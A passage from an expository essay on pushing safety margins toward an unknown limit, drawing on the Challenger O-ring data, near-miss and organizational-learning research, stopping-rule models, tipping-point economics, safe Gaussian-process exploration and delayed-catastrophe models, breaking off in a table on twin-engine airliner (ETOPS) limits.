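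Weather can change the limit too, and the forecast for Challenger's launch was 22°F colder than the coldest earlier flight. The estimate from Laplace's rule depends heavily on which flights count as similar. With all 24, it gives a 3.8 percent chance of failure. Only four flights had launched with joints at 63°F or below, and counting only those gives 1 in 6. No flight had launched below 53°F, and with no flights to count, the rule gives the 1 in 2 it started from. This shows that the flight count alone offered no information about a launch at 31°F, though 1 in 2 is not a serious estimate of the risk.

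To estimate the risk at an untried temperature, an analyst has to extrapolate from temperatures that have been tried. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, did this with data from the 23 earlier flights whose boosters could be inspected. The plot that participants discussed on the eve of the Challenger launch left out the 16 flights with no damage to a field joint. Among the other seven, the coldest flight had the most damaged O-rings, but the warmest, at 75°F, had two, so the points formed a U shape with no clear trend.

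The flight-by-flight list in Simonoff (1999), a statistics handout, shows how much the 16 undamaged flights matter. The four coldest of the 23 flights were all among the seven with damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff of four was chosen after seeing the data.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with another quantity. They estimated that the chance of catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, and that waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent. All the flights behind these estimates had ended safely, but the condition of their O-rings varied, and that variation made it possible to estimate the risk.

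A committee of the National Research Council did a similar exercise in 1988 as part of a review of shuttle risk. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* sets out the steps. The committee fitted the chance that gas erodes the primary ring in a single field joint, using joint temperature and the pressure of the leak check. At the 200 pounds per square inch NASA was using by then, the fitted formula gives roughly these values:

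| Joint temperature | Chance that gas erodes the primary ring in a given field joint |
|---|---|
| 75°F | 1% |
| 60°F | 13% |
| 53°F | 33% |
| 31°F | 95% |

On earlier flights, gas had blown past 7 of the 24 eroded primary rings, or 29 percent. Multiplying that by the 95 percent chance of erosion at 31°F gives a 28 percent chance that a given joint's primary ring would erode and let gas past. If the six field joints behaved independently, as the committee's model assumes, the chance that at least one would depend on its backup ring for the seal was about 86 percent.

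The remaining step is to estimate the chance that the backup ring then fails. No backup ring had ever failed in flight, so the committee had no flight failures to base an estimate on and turned to engineering evidence such as joint rotation and Boisjoly's "jump ball" letter.

The committee offered its figures only as an illustration, and 31°F is well outside the data. Its 90 percent interval for the chance of erosion at that temperature runs from 50 to 100 percent, but even 50 percent is about ten times the average rate for field joints on earlier flights. The committee also found no significant effect of leak-check pressure on field-joint erosion once it allowed for temperature. It called this curious because investigators had blamed the higher pressure for blowing holes in the putty. With so few damaged joints, a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

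Both analyses came after the accident, when everyone knew to examine temperature. But Thiokol's engineers had pointed to it the night before the launch, and the flight records were already on file. An analyst who plotted all 23 flights that evening would have had good reason to expect more damage in the cold, but could not have estimated the chance of disaster precisely.

### How people read a near miss

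A near miss is an event that ended well but could have ended in failure. Several of the shuttle flights with damaged O-rings were near misses. By the reasoning above, a near miss should usually make people more worried, because near misses are more common in dangerous systems than in safe ones. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether it does.

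In one study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors evaluated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss that avoided failure by luck. They gave the manager credit for that luck, rating the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

Other experiments tested what people do next by having them make decisions for a robotic rover on Mars, where driving in bad conditions could damage its wheels. In one version, everyone saw the same failure data, and the group that also read a closing paragraph about earlier near misses was more likely to choose the riskier option. In another version, students ran the rover day by day, could look up estimates of wheel damage, and received payoffs that depended on how they did.

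Reading about earlier near misses can be a sound reason to lower an estimate of risk, because survival is evidence. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that near misses made people feel less danger without necessarily improving their knowledge of it. Participants who read about near misses felt safer and took more risk than others who had the same statistics.

These experiments support the idea that people tend to misread near misses, but they cannot show how often an organization's reviews would correct the mistake. A student who wrecked an imaginary rover lost only a small payoff, and participants worked alone, with no colleagues to object. NASA reviewed its flights in groups, where an engineer like Boisjoly could say that a success had been a near miss.

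*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) later found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they describe it to themselves. In scenarios that included an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen became complacent, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. For example, one person could truthfully say that the backup ring worked on the seventeenth shuttle flight, and another that only the backup ring prevented an explosion.

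*Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety professionals, calls the research unequivocal that people more often find near misses reassuring than alarming. A study described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* suggests that organizations can change this. Management researcher Peter Madsen and his colleagues examined in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010 and found that NASA was better at recognizing near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project.

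### What launch organizations learn

In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) had earlier studied whether organizations learn different amounts from successes and failures. They examined rocket launches to orbit, where success and failure are usually easy to tell apart. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Madsen and Desai used a logistic regression to estimate how an organization's past successes and failures affected its chance of failing again.

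Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail later than those that had not. Madsen and Desai also estimated that after a year, organizations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates held for a second year, 79 percent and about 12 percent would remain. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that the researchers found little significant learning from success but did not rule it out in other settings.

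Their explanation is that failure makes people search for causes. In 2002 foam insulation broke off during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated very little. After a similar loss of foam destroyed Columbia the following year, investigators went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, raised a serious problem with the statistical evidence. They examined the method used in studies, including Madsen and Desai's, that predict the next outcome from running totals of past successes and past failures. They tested it on simulated data with no learning, in which each of 1,000 attempts had a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. They still estimated that past failures made the next failure less likely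 and that past successes made it more likely. Across many such data sets, the method produced statistically significant effects far more often than chance should allow.

The reason is how the totals accumulate. In the attempts after one failure, up to and including the next, the total of past failures stays constant while the total of past successes grows. Every such stretch, except perhaps the last, ends with its only failure. The failure therefore comes when the total of successes is highest, so a line fitted to the stretch slopes upward. As a result, the regression gives past successes a positive effect on failure, and to keep the overall failure rate level, it has to give past failures a negative one.

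Bennett and Snyder repeated the exercise with records of US liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. The method showed strong learning from failure with real outcomes, but it showed an effect about twice as large with randomly assigned deaths. They then used a method without the flaw to test whether a patient's death within a day of surgery affected the next operation at the same hospital. If anything, the next patient's risk was roughly 70 percent higher, though the uncertainty was wide. This is possibly because the problem in the first operation persisted into the next.

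They did not reanalyze the launch data, and they stressed that differences between studies might weaken or remove the problem. Madsen and Desai's finding could still be right, but the 89 and 34 percent figures come from the kind of regression in question, so they are open to the same doubts. Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments are not, because the groups they compared differed only in what participants had read.

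The flaw also matters for Starbuck and Milliken's argument that success leads organizations to cut their margins, which makes failure more likely. A long run of successes followed by an accident is not good evidence for this, because a system with a constant failure rate and unchanged margins can produce the same record.

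## How far to push toward a limit whose position is unknown

Each time an organization cuts its safety margin, it moves to a level it has never tried before. Whether it should cut further depends on what it could gain, what it could lose and where it thinks the limit lies. A simple model combines these three factors.

### A model with no warnings

Let *x* be how hard an organization pushes its system, for example the payload of a rocket or the number of people in an elevator. Running the system at level *x* is worth *x*. The limit is fixed at an unknown point above the current level. The system works perfectly below the limit and shows no sign of strain. Crossing the limit destroys the system, so the organization loses the *x* it had and suffers a further loss *c*, such as lawsuits, repairs or deaths. The organization can stop at any level it has reached and stay there safely.

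Suppose the organization considers raising the level by 0.001. Write *h*(*x*) for the hazard per unit of further movement, so that the hazard of this step is about 0.001 × *h*(*x*). The step gains 0.001 if it succeeds and loses *x* + *c* if it crosses the limit. It therefore pays as long as

*h*(*x*) × (*x* + *c*) < 1

The stopping point is the level at which the left side reaches 1. Even if *h*(*x*) stays the same, *x* + *c* grows with every step, because an organization that has pushed further has more to lose.

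The same rule applies to a larger step. Suppose a lighter casing would add 1 percent to the value of a rocket program, and an accident would destroy the program and cause further losses equal to its value. The casing is worth adopting only if the chance that it causes an accident is below 0.01/2.01, or about 1 in 200. At NASA, engineers put the risk of a flight at 1 in 100 and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If they disagreed as widely about the casing, the engineers would reject it and the managers would adopt it, and both would be applying the rule correctly.

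The rule needs a value for *h*(*x*), and that comes from the organization's prior.

### A limit somewhere below a known maximum

Suppose the organization thinks the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Once it has safely reached *x*, the limit must be in the remaining stretch of length 1 − *x*, so *h*(*x*) is 1/(1 − *x*). The rule becomes *x* + *c* < 1 − *x*, so the organization should stop at (1 − *c*)/2.

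With *c* = 0.2, that is 0.4. The table follows an organization that moves up in steps of 0.1.

| Step | Hazard of the step | Average gain from taking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 10.0% | +0.070 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 11.1% | +0.056 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 12.5% | +0.038 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 14.3% | +0.014 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 16.7% | −0.017 |

The chance of surviving the four worthwhile steps is 60 percent, so a rational organization accepts a 40 percent chance of disaster. This supports Starbuck and Milliken's claim that a disaster can follow from a series of decisions that were all reasonable. But it goes against their claim that the cuts continue until something breaks, because in the other 60 percent of cases the organization stops at 0.4 and never has an accident.

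The 40 percent figure seems high because *c* is low. At 0.2, the harm from the disaster, apart from the loss of the system itself, is only a fifth of the most the system could ever yield. With *c* = 0.5 the stopping point falls to 0.25, and with *c* at 1 or more the organization should not take even the first step. For a vehicle with seven people aboard, *c* is probably near or above 1.

In the model, stopping at 0.4 is worth 0.16 on average. An organization that knew the limit could go right up to it and would get 0.5 on average. It would therefore make sense to pay up to 0.34 for a bench test that revealed the limit, which is about twice what stopping at 0.4 without the test is worth.

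### A hazard that stays constant

Now suppose the organization knows of no maximum and thinks each further unit of movement is as dangerous as the last. Then *h*(*x*) is a constant *k*, and the organization should stop at 1/*k* − *c*. If *k* = 2, the limit lies at 0.5 on average, as before. With *c* = 0.2 the organization stops at 0.3, sooner than under the even spread. Its chance of disaster is still higher, at about 45 percent, because a constant hazard makes limits close to the starting point more likely.

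Here the next step never becomes more dangerous. The organization stops only because it has accumulated more to lose.

### A hazard that falls

An organization may not even know the scale of the limit, which could be 2 or 2,000. One way to model this is to start at level 1 and let the chance of surviving to level *x* be *x* to the power −*a*, with *a* below 1. The hazard per unit is then *a*/*x*, which falls as the level rises. If reaching level *x* safely gains *x* and crossing the limit loses *c*, each further step raises the expected gain once *x* is above *ac*/(1 − *a*), so there is no stopping point beyond that level.

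If *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, every step up from level 1 is worthwhile. The chance of surviving to *x* is 1 divided by the square root of *x*, so each doubling has a 29 percent chance of failure. Doubling from 1 to 2 gives an average payoff of 1.12, which is better than keeping 1. Later doublings offer an even larger gain relative to what the organization already has.

After ten doublings the level is 1,024, and the chance of getting that far is 1 in 32. A plan to stop there is worth about 31 on average. A plan to double twenty times is worth about 1,023, although it succeeds only about once in a thousand tries. Whatever level the organization chooses, a higher one looks better. If it always follows this reasoning, it never stops, and it is certain to cross the limit eventually and lose everything.

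This result depends on the unusual assumptions that the limit has no maximum and that doubling the level always doubles its value. If level *x* were worth only the square root of *x*, even the first doubling would be a bad bet.

Kumar (2005), in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, discusses the second assumption in a related problem that the economist Murray Kemp posed in 1976. The owner of a resource such as an oil field has to decide how fast to use it up without knowing how much there is. Kumar finds that, after a possible opening phase, the best rate of use falls over time if the hazard of running out rises, stays constant if the hazard is constant, and rises if the hazard falls. Kumar considers a constant hazard unrealistic for a stock that must be finite, and a falling one even more so. The same applies to safety limits, since no cable can hold an infinite load.

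### What success changes and what it does not

Each prior gives a different estimate of the margin left after a series of successes. For each one, the table shows how much further the organization could push before it had an even chance of exceeding the limit.

| Prior | Margin at even odds, after safely reaching *x* | Where to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Limit equally likely anywhere from 0 to 1 | (1 − *x*)/2, which shrinks | (1 − *c*)/2 |
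| Constant hazard *k* | 0.69/*k*, which stays the same | 1/*k* − *c* |
| Falling hazard, with *a* = 0.5 | 3*x*, which grows | Nowhere, once *x* is above *c* |

Under the even spread, an organization that has safely reached 0.3 should raise its average estimate of the limit from 0.5 to 0.65. But its average margin has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.35, because it has moved up by 0.3 while its estimate has risen by only 0.15. Someone who looked only at the estimate would feel reassured, even though the next step has become more dangerous.

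The stopping point does not move. The hazard at 0.4 is the chance of crossing the limit just above 0.4, given that the limit is not below 0.4, so the calculation already includes all the earlier successes. The same is true with a constant hazard. In either case the organization could write down its stopping point before taking the first step. Success alone would never be a reason to revise it, though a measurement of the system's strength or a change in how much harm an accident would do could be.

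This contradicts the claim that each passed test justifies another. Passing a test makes the next cut possible, but whether that cut is worthwhile depends on the prior belief about where the limit lies. Cutting the margin indefinitely is reasonable only if one believes the hazard falls with each cut.

People can adopt that belief without noticing. Suppose a manager applies Laplace's rule to successive cuts, each of which raises the level by 1. The hazard of the next cut, 1/(*n* + 2), falls with each success, and its average gain is (1 − *c*)/(*n* + 2), which is positive after any number of successes if *c* is below 1. With the Jeffreys prior, the average gain is positive whenever *n* + 1 is greater than *c*. Both calculations are correct, but the manager has treated cuts to untested levels as if they were repeated throws of the same die.

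A falling hazard can still be reasonable over part of the range. Suppose an elevator owner buys an unlabeled cable that is equally likely to be a weak kind, with a limit somewhere between 0 and 1, or a strong kind, with a limit somewhere between 0 and 10. If the cable holds a load of 0.8, the chance that it is the strong kind rises from 50 to 82 percent. This is the best case for managers who take confidence from success, because their successes help show what kind of system they have.

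The example also shows that the stopping rule can stop too early. With *c* = 0.2, an owner who considers only the next small step stops at about 0.81, because the cable may still be the weak kind and a little more load is too risky. An owner who compares whole plans would go on to 4.9, accepting a three in four chance of breaking the cable for the sake of the large gain if it is strong. The rule is reliable when the hazard never falls, but otherwise the owner has to look further ahead. Even so, the owner could have made the plan to reach 4.9 before loading the cable.

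### When others bear part of the loss

So far one organization has received all the gains and suffered all the losses. Suppose instead that an accident causes losses of 0.8 beyond the loss of the system, and that the organization bears only 0.2 of this while people outside it bear the rest. Under the even spread, the organization stops at 0.4, accepting a 40 percent chance of disaster, whereas the public, counting the full loss, would stop at 0.1, where the chance is 10 percent.

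At 0.4 the organization expects to gain 0.16. Including the outsiders' losses turns this into an average loss of 0.08, so the public would have been better off if the organization had never begun. This calculation favors the organization because it counts the whole value of *x* as a benefit to the public. If only four-fifths of that value reached the public, the public would not want even the first step.

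The two sides agree about the limit and every probability, so better data would not close the gap. Making the organization pay the remaining 0.6 after an accident would move its stopping point to 0.1, provided it could still pay with its system destroyed. Under the even spread, an advance fee of 0.6 per unit of level would have the same effect, but whoever set it would need to know both the prior and the size of the loss.

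With a constant hazard of 2, the organization stops at 0.3 and the public would not start. A falling hazard removes the disagreement at high levels. With *a* = 0.5, every step is worthwhile once the level is above *c*, so beyond 0.8 even the public would want to continue forever. For anyone who believes the hazard falls, counting outsiders' losses only delays the point at which endless cutting seems worthwhile.

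### The economics of tipping points

Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, mostly for natural resources. They call the limit a tipping point or threshold. Many of their models treat the danger as a chance of disaster in each period of time, so disaster eventually comes even if people stop pushing. Diekert (2017) argues in *Threatening thresholds* that it is more realistic to place the danger at an unknown level, so that people can avoid disaster by staying at a level they have already reached safely. The simple model above also places the danger at an unknown level. The shuttle faced both kinds of danger, since a joint could also fail on a flight no harsher than earlier ones.

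In *Endangered aquifers*, Tsur and Zemel study groundwater that an unwanted event could spoil. Without such a threat, the best policy usually leads the water stock toward a single resting level, but they find that the threat can widen this level into a range. The simple model shows why. Under the even spread with *c* = 0.2, an organization that starts below 0.4 should move up to 0.4. One that already runs safely at 0.6 should stay there, although going from 0.4 to 0.6 was a bad gamble. So a reckless organization that has been lucky has no reason to retreat unless the limit moves, as it did because of the cold on the morning of the Challenger launch.

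Diekert's example is a freshwater reservoir that seawater will ruin if people draw too much, but nobody knows how much is too much. Drawing more shows only whether the new amount is safe, not how close the limit is. Diekert compares this to blowing up a balloon, where people have a good idea of what size is usually safe but cannot tell when the one in their hands will burst.

Diekert proves that, under these conditions, a single owner should increase use once or never. An owner who does not increase use this year learns nothing and faces the same choice next year, so waiting has no purpose. Reaching a higher level carries the same total risk whether the owner gets there in one jump or in many steps, and one jump brings the benefit sooner. The proof requires that the hazard never falls as use rises.

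The owner also takes smaller risks when more use is already known to be safe. In Diekert's worked example, the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the value of use grows with the square root of the amount used, and the owner values next year at 80 percent of this year. An owner who knows of no safe level should raise use to about 0.42. One who already uses 0.2 safely should go to 0.4, and one who uses 0.39 safely should stay at that level.

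If no warning comes before failure, an organization does not make an accident less likely by moving in small steps, contrary to the common view. Forty steps of 0.01 carry the same 40 percent chance of disaster as one jump to 0.4. The small steps only delay the benefits and any accident.

Diekert admits that few real resources follow this pattern of one increase followed by either collapse or steady use. He identifies two conditions that can make repeated steps worthwhile even without warnings. One is that a larger overshoot does enough extra damage to outweigh the delay. The other is that people cannot make the whole change at once. Both hold in the climate model in *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), where a policymaker learns about the threshold by watching how the climate responds in each period. In their simulations, the possibility of tipping lowers optimal peak warming by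 up to 0.5°C.

Diekert also extends the problem of outsiders' losses to several users who share one limit. Each user keeps the whole immediate gain from drawing more, but all of them share the risk. In the worked example with no known safe level, a single owner uses about 0.42 of the resource, five users acting separately use 0.75 between them, and ten use all of it and are certain to destroy it. A successful increase also shows everyone that the new level is safe, and because no user counts this benefit to the others, each has less reason to draw more. Diekert gives conditions under which the shared risk has the stronger effect, and in the worked example it always does.

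The users do better when they already have something valuable to protect. Ten users who know that a little over 0.6 is safe will go no further, out of self-interest, if they expect the others to do the same. But if they expect the others to take everything, each is better off grabbing a share first. Diekert cites a laboratory experiment by Bochet and colleagues in which participants failed to settle on the cautious outcome, though he notes that it was unclear whether they could talk to each other.

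### When to find the limit as fast as possible

In these models the owner decides exactly how hard to push, but in practice the load also varies with things like weather and demand. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) studies an owner who draws from a reserve that also rises and falls at random. If the reserve falls to some unknown level, the system tips and continues in a worse condition, in which the remaining reserve still has value.

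The owner has to track both the current reserve and the lowest it has ever been. While the reserve is above its previous low, the owner runs no risk of tipping the system and learns nothing about the limit, because the reserve has been lower before without harm. Risk and learning return only when the reserve falls to a new low. For safety margins, this means that a thousand uses at familiar loads don't change the estimate of the limit, and only a use that goes further than any before is informative.

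Décamps and colleagues find three possible cases when the reserve is at its lowest level so far. In the first, the owner should let it grow and withdraw only what rises above a certain ceiling. In the second, the owner should withdraw a large amount at once and then follow that same policy. In the third, no best policy exists, and the owner should try to find the limit "as fast as possible".

To illustrate the last result, suppose the reserve is at 50, which would be the ideal level if the system had already tipped. If it has not tipped, the owner would prefer to draw the reserve down to 30. Suppose also that the limit is at 45. If the owner takes all 20 units at once, the system tips and only 30 units remain, when the owner would now want 50. If the owner instead draws the reserve down continuously, the owner can stop as soon as the system tips, with 45 units left.

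The stream of withdrawals should be fast, because the owner prefers gains now to gains later. Going slightly faster is better at any finite speed, but an infinite speed amounts to a single large withdrawal, which overshoots the limit. The owner can therefore get as close as desired to the best result, but no policy achieves it.

The advice to hurry rests on the assumptions that the owner notices the tipping at once and can stop there, and that enough remains afterward to be worth saving. An engineer who pulls on a cable sample until it snaps is in that position, since the only loss is the sample. On a crewed shuttle, the first crossing of the limit can kill the people aboard, and a gradual approach then saves nothing. Nearly all these models include the assumption that the owner notices a crossing at once, but *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) drops it.

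## When small steps give warning, and when they do not

If a system gives no sign of strain before it fails, forty small steps toward the limit are as dangerous as one jump. Small steps are safer only if signs of trouble appear before the limit and the organization stops when it sees them.

Suppose again that the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, but that the system now creaks whenever it is within 0.05 of the limit. An organization plans to go up to 0.4 and will stop if it hears a creak. Its chance of disaster now depends on the size of its steps, whereas without the creaking it would be 40 percent however the organization got there.

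| Size of each step | Chance of crossing the limit on the way to 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 0.4 (one jump) | 35% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0% |

A step of 0.1 can take the system past the limit from a quiet level 0.07 below it. A step of 0.05 cannot cross the limit from a quiet level, because the system already creaks at any level that close to the limit. Cutting the step from 0.4 to 0.2 helps very little, because 0.2 is still much larger than the range in which the system creaks.

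With steps of 0.05, the organization no longer needs to stop at 0.4 and can continue until it hears a creak, which happens on average at 0.475. An organization that knew the limit exactly would get 0.5 on average, so a reliable warning is almost as good as a bench test. But the organization has to know how early the warning comes. If the system creaks only within 0.02 of the limit, an organization that keeps taking steps of 0.05 will cross the limit without hearing anything three times out of five.

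The shuttle's booster joints did give warnings, so small steps could have helped NASA, but its managers kept launching after they saw burned O-rings. The last step was also a large one because of the cold.

### Searching without leaving safe ground

Some patients with spinal cord injuries have electrodes implanted along the spine to help with rehabilitation. Certain patterns of stimulation help and others may hurt, and nobody knows in advance which are which. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm for finding a good setting in problems like this without trying a harmful one.

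The user supplies a minimum acceptable score, at least one setting that is known to be safe, and the most that the score can change between one setting and another a given distance away. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the score of every setting from the tests so far, with error bounds. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings have similar scores and is less certain about settings far from any test.
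2. It takes the lower error bound of a setting it already counts as safe and subtracts the most that the score could fall on the way to a new setting. If the result is at or above the minimum, it admits the new setting.
3. Among the admitted settings, it picks out those that might have the best score and those whose test might allow it to admit more.
4. It tests the one with the widest error bounds.

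Suppose a known setting has a safety score of 8, the minimum is 5, and the score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The score could then fall to 5 after 3 units, so the algorithm can move up to 3 units. If the measurement may be off by 1, the true score could be as low as 7, and the algorithm can move only 2 units.

Now suppose the score really falls by only half a point per unit, so the limit is 6 units away. Each measurement happens to be right, but the user still allows for an error of 1.

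| Distance from the start | Measured score | Permitted further move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |

The steps keep shrinking, and the search never gets beyond 4 units, where the score is 6. The allowance for error leaves a one-point margin that the algorithm cannot use up.

Testing the same setting again can reduce that margin. If repeated tests cut the possible error from 1 to 0.25, the permitted move from the starting point grows from 2 units to 2.75. Another success at a familiar level can therefore justify going further, which was not true in the model without warnings. This is because each test now gives a score that can be compared with the minimum, while a simple pass would give no information about how close the limit is.

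The algorithm may still miss the best setting, because it cannot cross a region of unacceptable scores to reach a better region beyond it. Sui and colleagues therefore compare its result with the best score a safe search could reach. They prove that, with a probability the user chooses in advance, the algorithm gets close to that score without ever testing an unsafe setting.

### A cliff

The proof holds only if the score cannot change faster than the user assumed. Suppose the score stays at 8 for 2.5 units and then drops to 0 over the next tenth of a unit. An algorithm set to assume that the score changes by at most 1 per unit will test a setting 2 units away, measure a score of 8, treat another 2 units as safe, and may then move past the drop. Every earlier reading was excellent and gave no sign that the assumption was wrong.

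The correct figure here is 80 per unit. With that figure and no measurement error, the algorithm could move only about 0.04 units at a time and would need more than 60 steps to reach the edge. It would get there safely, but a user who thought the figure was 1 would have no reason to take such small steps. The model without warnings is an extreme case, in which the score is perfect up to the limit and zero beyond it, so no finite figure is large enough.

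Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the task is "hopeless" without any assumptions about the score. Later researchers have tried to make the assumption easier to supply. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) presents a version for tuning small four-rotor aircraft that does not require the user to state a maximum rate of change. It allows a setting if the model's lower bound on that setting's score is high enough. But those bounds still depend on the assumed speed at which scores vary, so a sudden drop can defeat this version too. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticizes most existing methods for using such assumptions in a way that adds "an additional critical hyperparameter", another number that the user has to get right.

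On the eve of the Challenger launch, Boisjoly could not say how much, at most, the joint could weaken for each degree of cold. Without an upper bound on that change, the algorithm's rule does not permit going below the coldest temperature already tried. Lund's first recommendation, not to launch below 53°F, was the same.

### How people search when a bad result ends the game

In *Better safe than sorry*, Schulz, Huys and colleagues (2016) tested how people handle a similar problem. They recruited 61 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants chose a number between 0 and 10, in steps of one half, and saw a score determined by an unknown smooth curve plus random noise. They had up to ten choices in each block and received a bonus that rose with their total score. If a score fell below a minimum, marked by a red line, the block ended and they could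 earn nothing more from it. On average about half of the available numbers were unsafe, and participants began with one safe number.

Participants scored much better than random choice would have, and their blocks lasted longer. Among the algorithm's categories, they favored numbers that were probably safe and numbers that might have the best score. They showed almost no preference for numbers whose test might reveal that others were safe. The simple rule that best matched their choices was to judge whether a number was safe, then look for the highest score among the safe ones. They mostly stayed near the number they started with.

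In a second experiment, 62 participants searched a grid of 441 points, with scores from 0 to 100. Each participant played ten blocks in random order. In five of them, a score below 50 ended the block. In both kinds of block, participants' choices depended most on whether a point was probably safe. Being probably safe multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a point by about 8 when a low score ended the block, and by about 4 when it did not. Again, participants did not try to extend the safe region. Avoiding low scores gained them nothing in the blocks without a penalty, and Schulz and colleagues suggest that the habit may have carried over from the other blocks.

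Caution did not always work. In the second experiment, participants in the penalized blocks lasted no longer than they would have by choosing at random, perhaps because safe points were harder to identify in two dimensions.

These results seem to contradict Starbuck and Milliken, since people who kept succeeding did not push steadily toward the limit. But the participants could see the minimum, received a numerical score after each choice and were penalized immediately for a bad one. A shuttle manager could not see the limit, and could record a flight with a burned O-ring as a success. Participants also had only ten choices, which left little time to benefit from finding new safe points, so ignoring them may have been sensible. The experiments suggest that people can be cautious near a visible limit, but they are weaker evidence about organizations that work for years near a limit they cannot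 see.

### When the limit may already be behind

Safe optimization also requires seeing the result of each step before taking the next. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) study what happens when results are delayed. They compare the problem to skating on thin ice, which cracks when the skater goes too far out but may hold for a while before it breaks. In their model the skater cannot hear the crack, so the ice seems sound until it gives way. The Greenland ice sheet may be similar, since warming could already have started a rapid melting that will take a long time to show.

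They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that it has not yet happened. To calculate it, take the prior probability that the limit lay within each past step, and multiply it by the chance that a catastrophe triggered by that step would still be on its way. If delays are exponentially distributed, that chance is e^(−*t*/*d*), where *t* is the time since the step and *d* is the average delay. Call the sum of these products *A*, and the prior probability that the limit lies beyond the highest level reached *B*. Then

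legacy = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

For example, suppose the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and the average delay is five years. An organization goes up to 0.4, either in one jump or in four steps of 0.1. The table shows the legacy if no accident has happened.

| How it reached 0.4 | Legacy just after arriving | Legacy after ten more years at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One jump | 40% | 8% |
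| Four steps, one year apart | 34% | 6% |
| Four steps, ten years apart | 16% | 3% |

Four successful steps in quick succession are hardly more reassuring than the jump, because most of the accidents they might cause would not have happened yet. Each year without an accident at an unchanged level makes it more likely that the level is safe. In the model of Décamps and colleagues, by contrast, crossing the limit has an immediate effect, so waiting adds no evidence.

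Slower steps do not change the chance that the limit lies below 0.4. They help only if the organization can use what it learns, for example by canceling the next step or preparing for an accident. In Liski and Salanié's model, a triggered catastrophe cannot be stopped, but pulling back may make it less harmful, just as the skater is better off falling through the ice near the shore.

The best response to a high legacy depends on how much pulling back helps. If it helps a lot, the planner should pull back and wait, even though nothing has gone wrong. As time passes without incident, the legacy falls and the planner can move forward again, possibly past the level where it first turned back. Liski and Salanié apply this to an epidemic that might overwhelm hospitals. If infections have risen quickly, a strict lockdown followed by a cautious reopening may be best, but the same planner might reasonably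 let infections rise further if they had reached the same level slowly.

If pulling back helps very little, a high legacy has the opposite effect. The planner should go further than it otherwise would, because the catastrophe is probably coming anyway and restraint would only give up the benefits available until then. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. It follows from their assumptions, but it would be dangerous if a manager who wanted to continue for other reasons exaggerated how hopeless the situation was.

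Guillouet and Martimort reach a similar view of the evidence with a model in which past actions accumulate and cannot be reversed. Once the total passes an unknown point, a catastrophe becomes possible at any time, but the decision-maker does not see when that point is passed. For the same total, survival is good evidence that the point is still ahead if most of the increase came long ago, but almost no evidence if it came recently.

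In their model, survival can also be a reason for more caution, because a decision-maker who becomes more confident that the point is still ahead has more reason to avoid crossing it. Managers in Starbuck and Milliken's account draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence and cut the margin again. In the model, the effect reverses near the highest level at which the point could lie. There, the decision-maker is almost sure of having passed it, so restraint has little value and the best policy is to act more freely.

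Both models assume that people can observe only the catastrophe itself, but inspection can sometimes reveal danger while there is still time to turn back. NASA's engineers found cracks in the turbine blades of engines that were still running, so they did not have to wait for a blade to break.

### Twin-engine airliners

Airlines have cut one safety margin over decades with considerable success. If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails, the other has to carry the aircraft to an airport, so regulators limit how far from an airport these aircraft may fly. The basic limit of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was 60 minutes of flying time on one engine. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the limit grew.

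| Year | Longest permitted flying time from an airport |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes, for flights over the Caribbean |
| 1985 | 120 minutes |
| 1988 | 180 minutes |
| 2000 | 207 minutes, only in the North Pacific and only when conditions ruled out the usual 180 |

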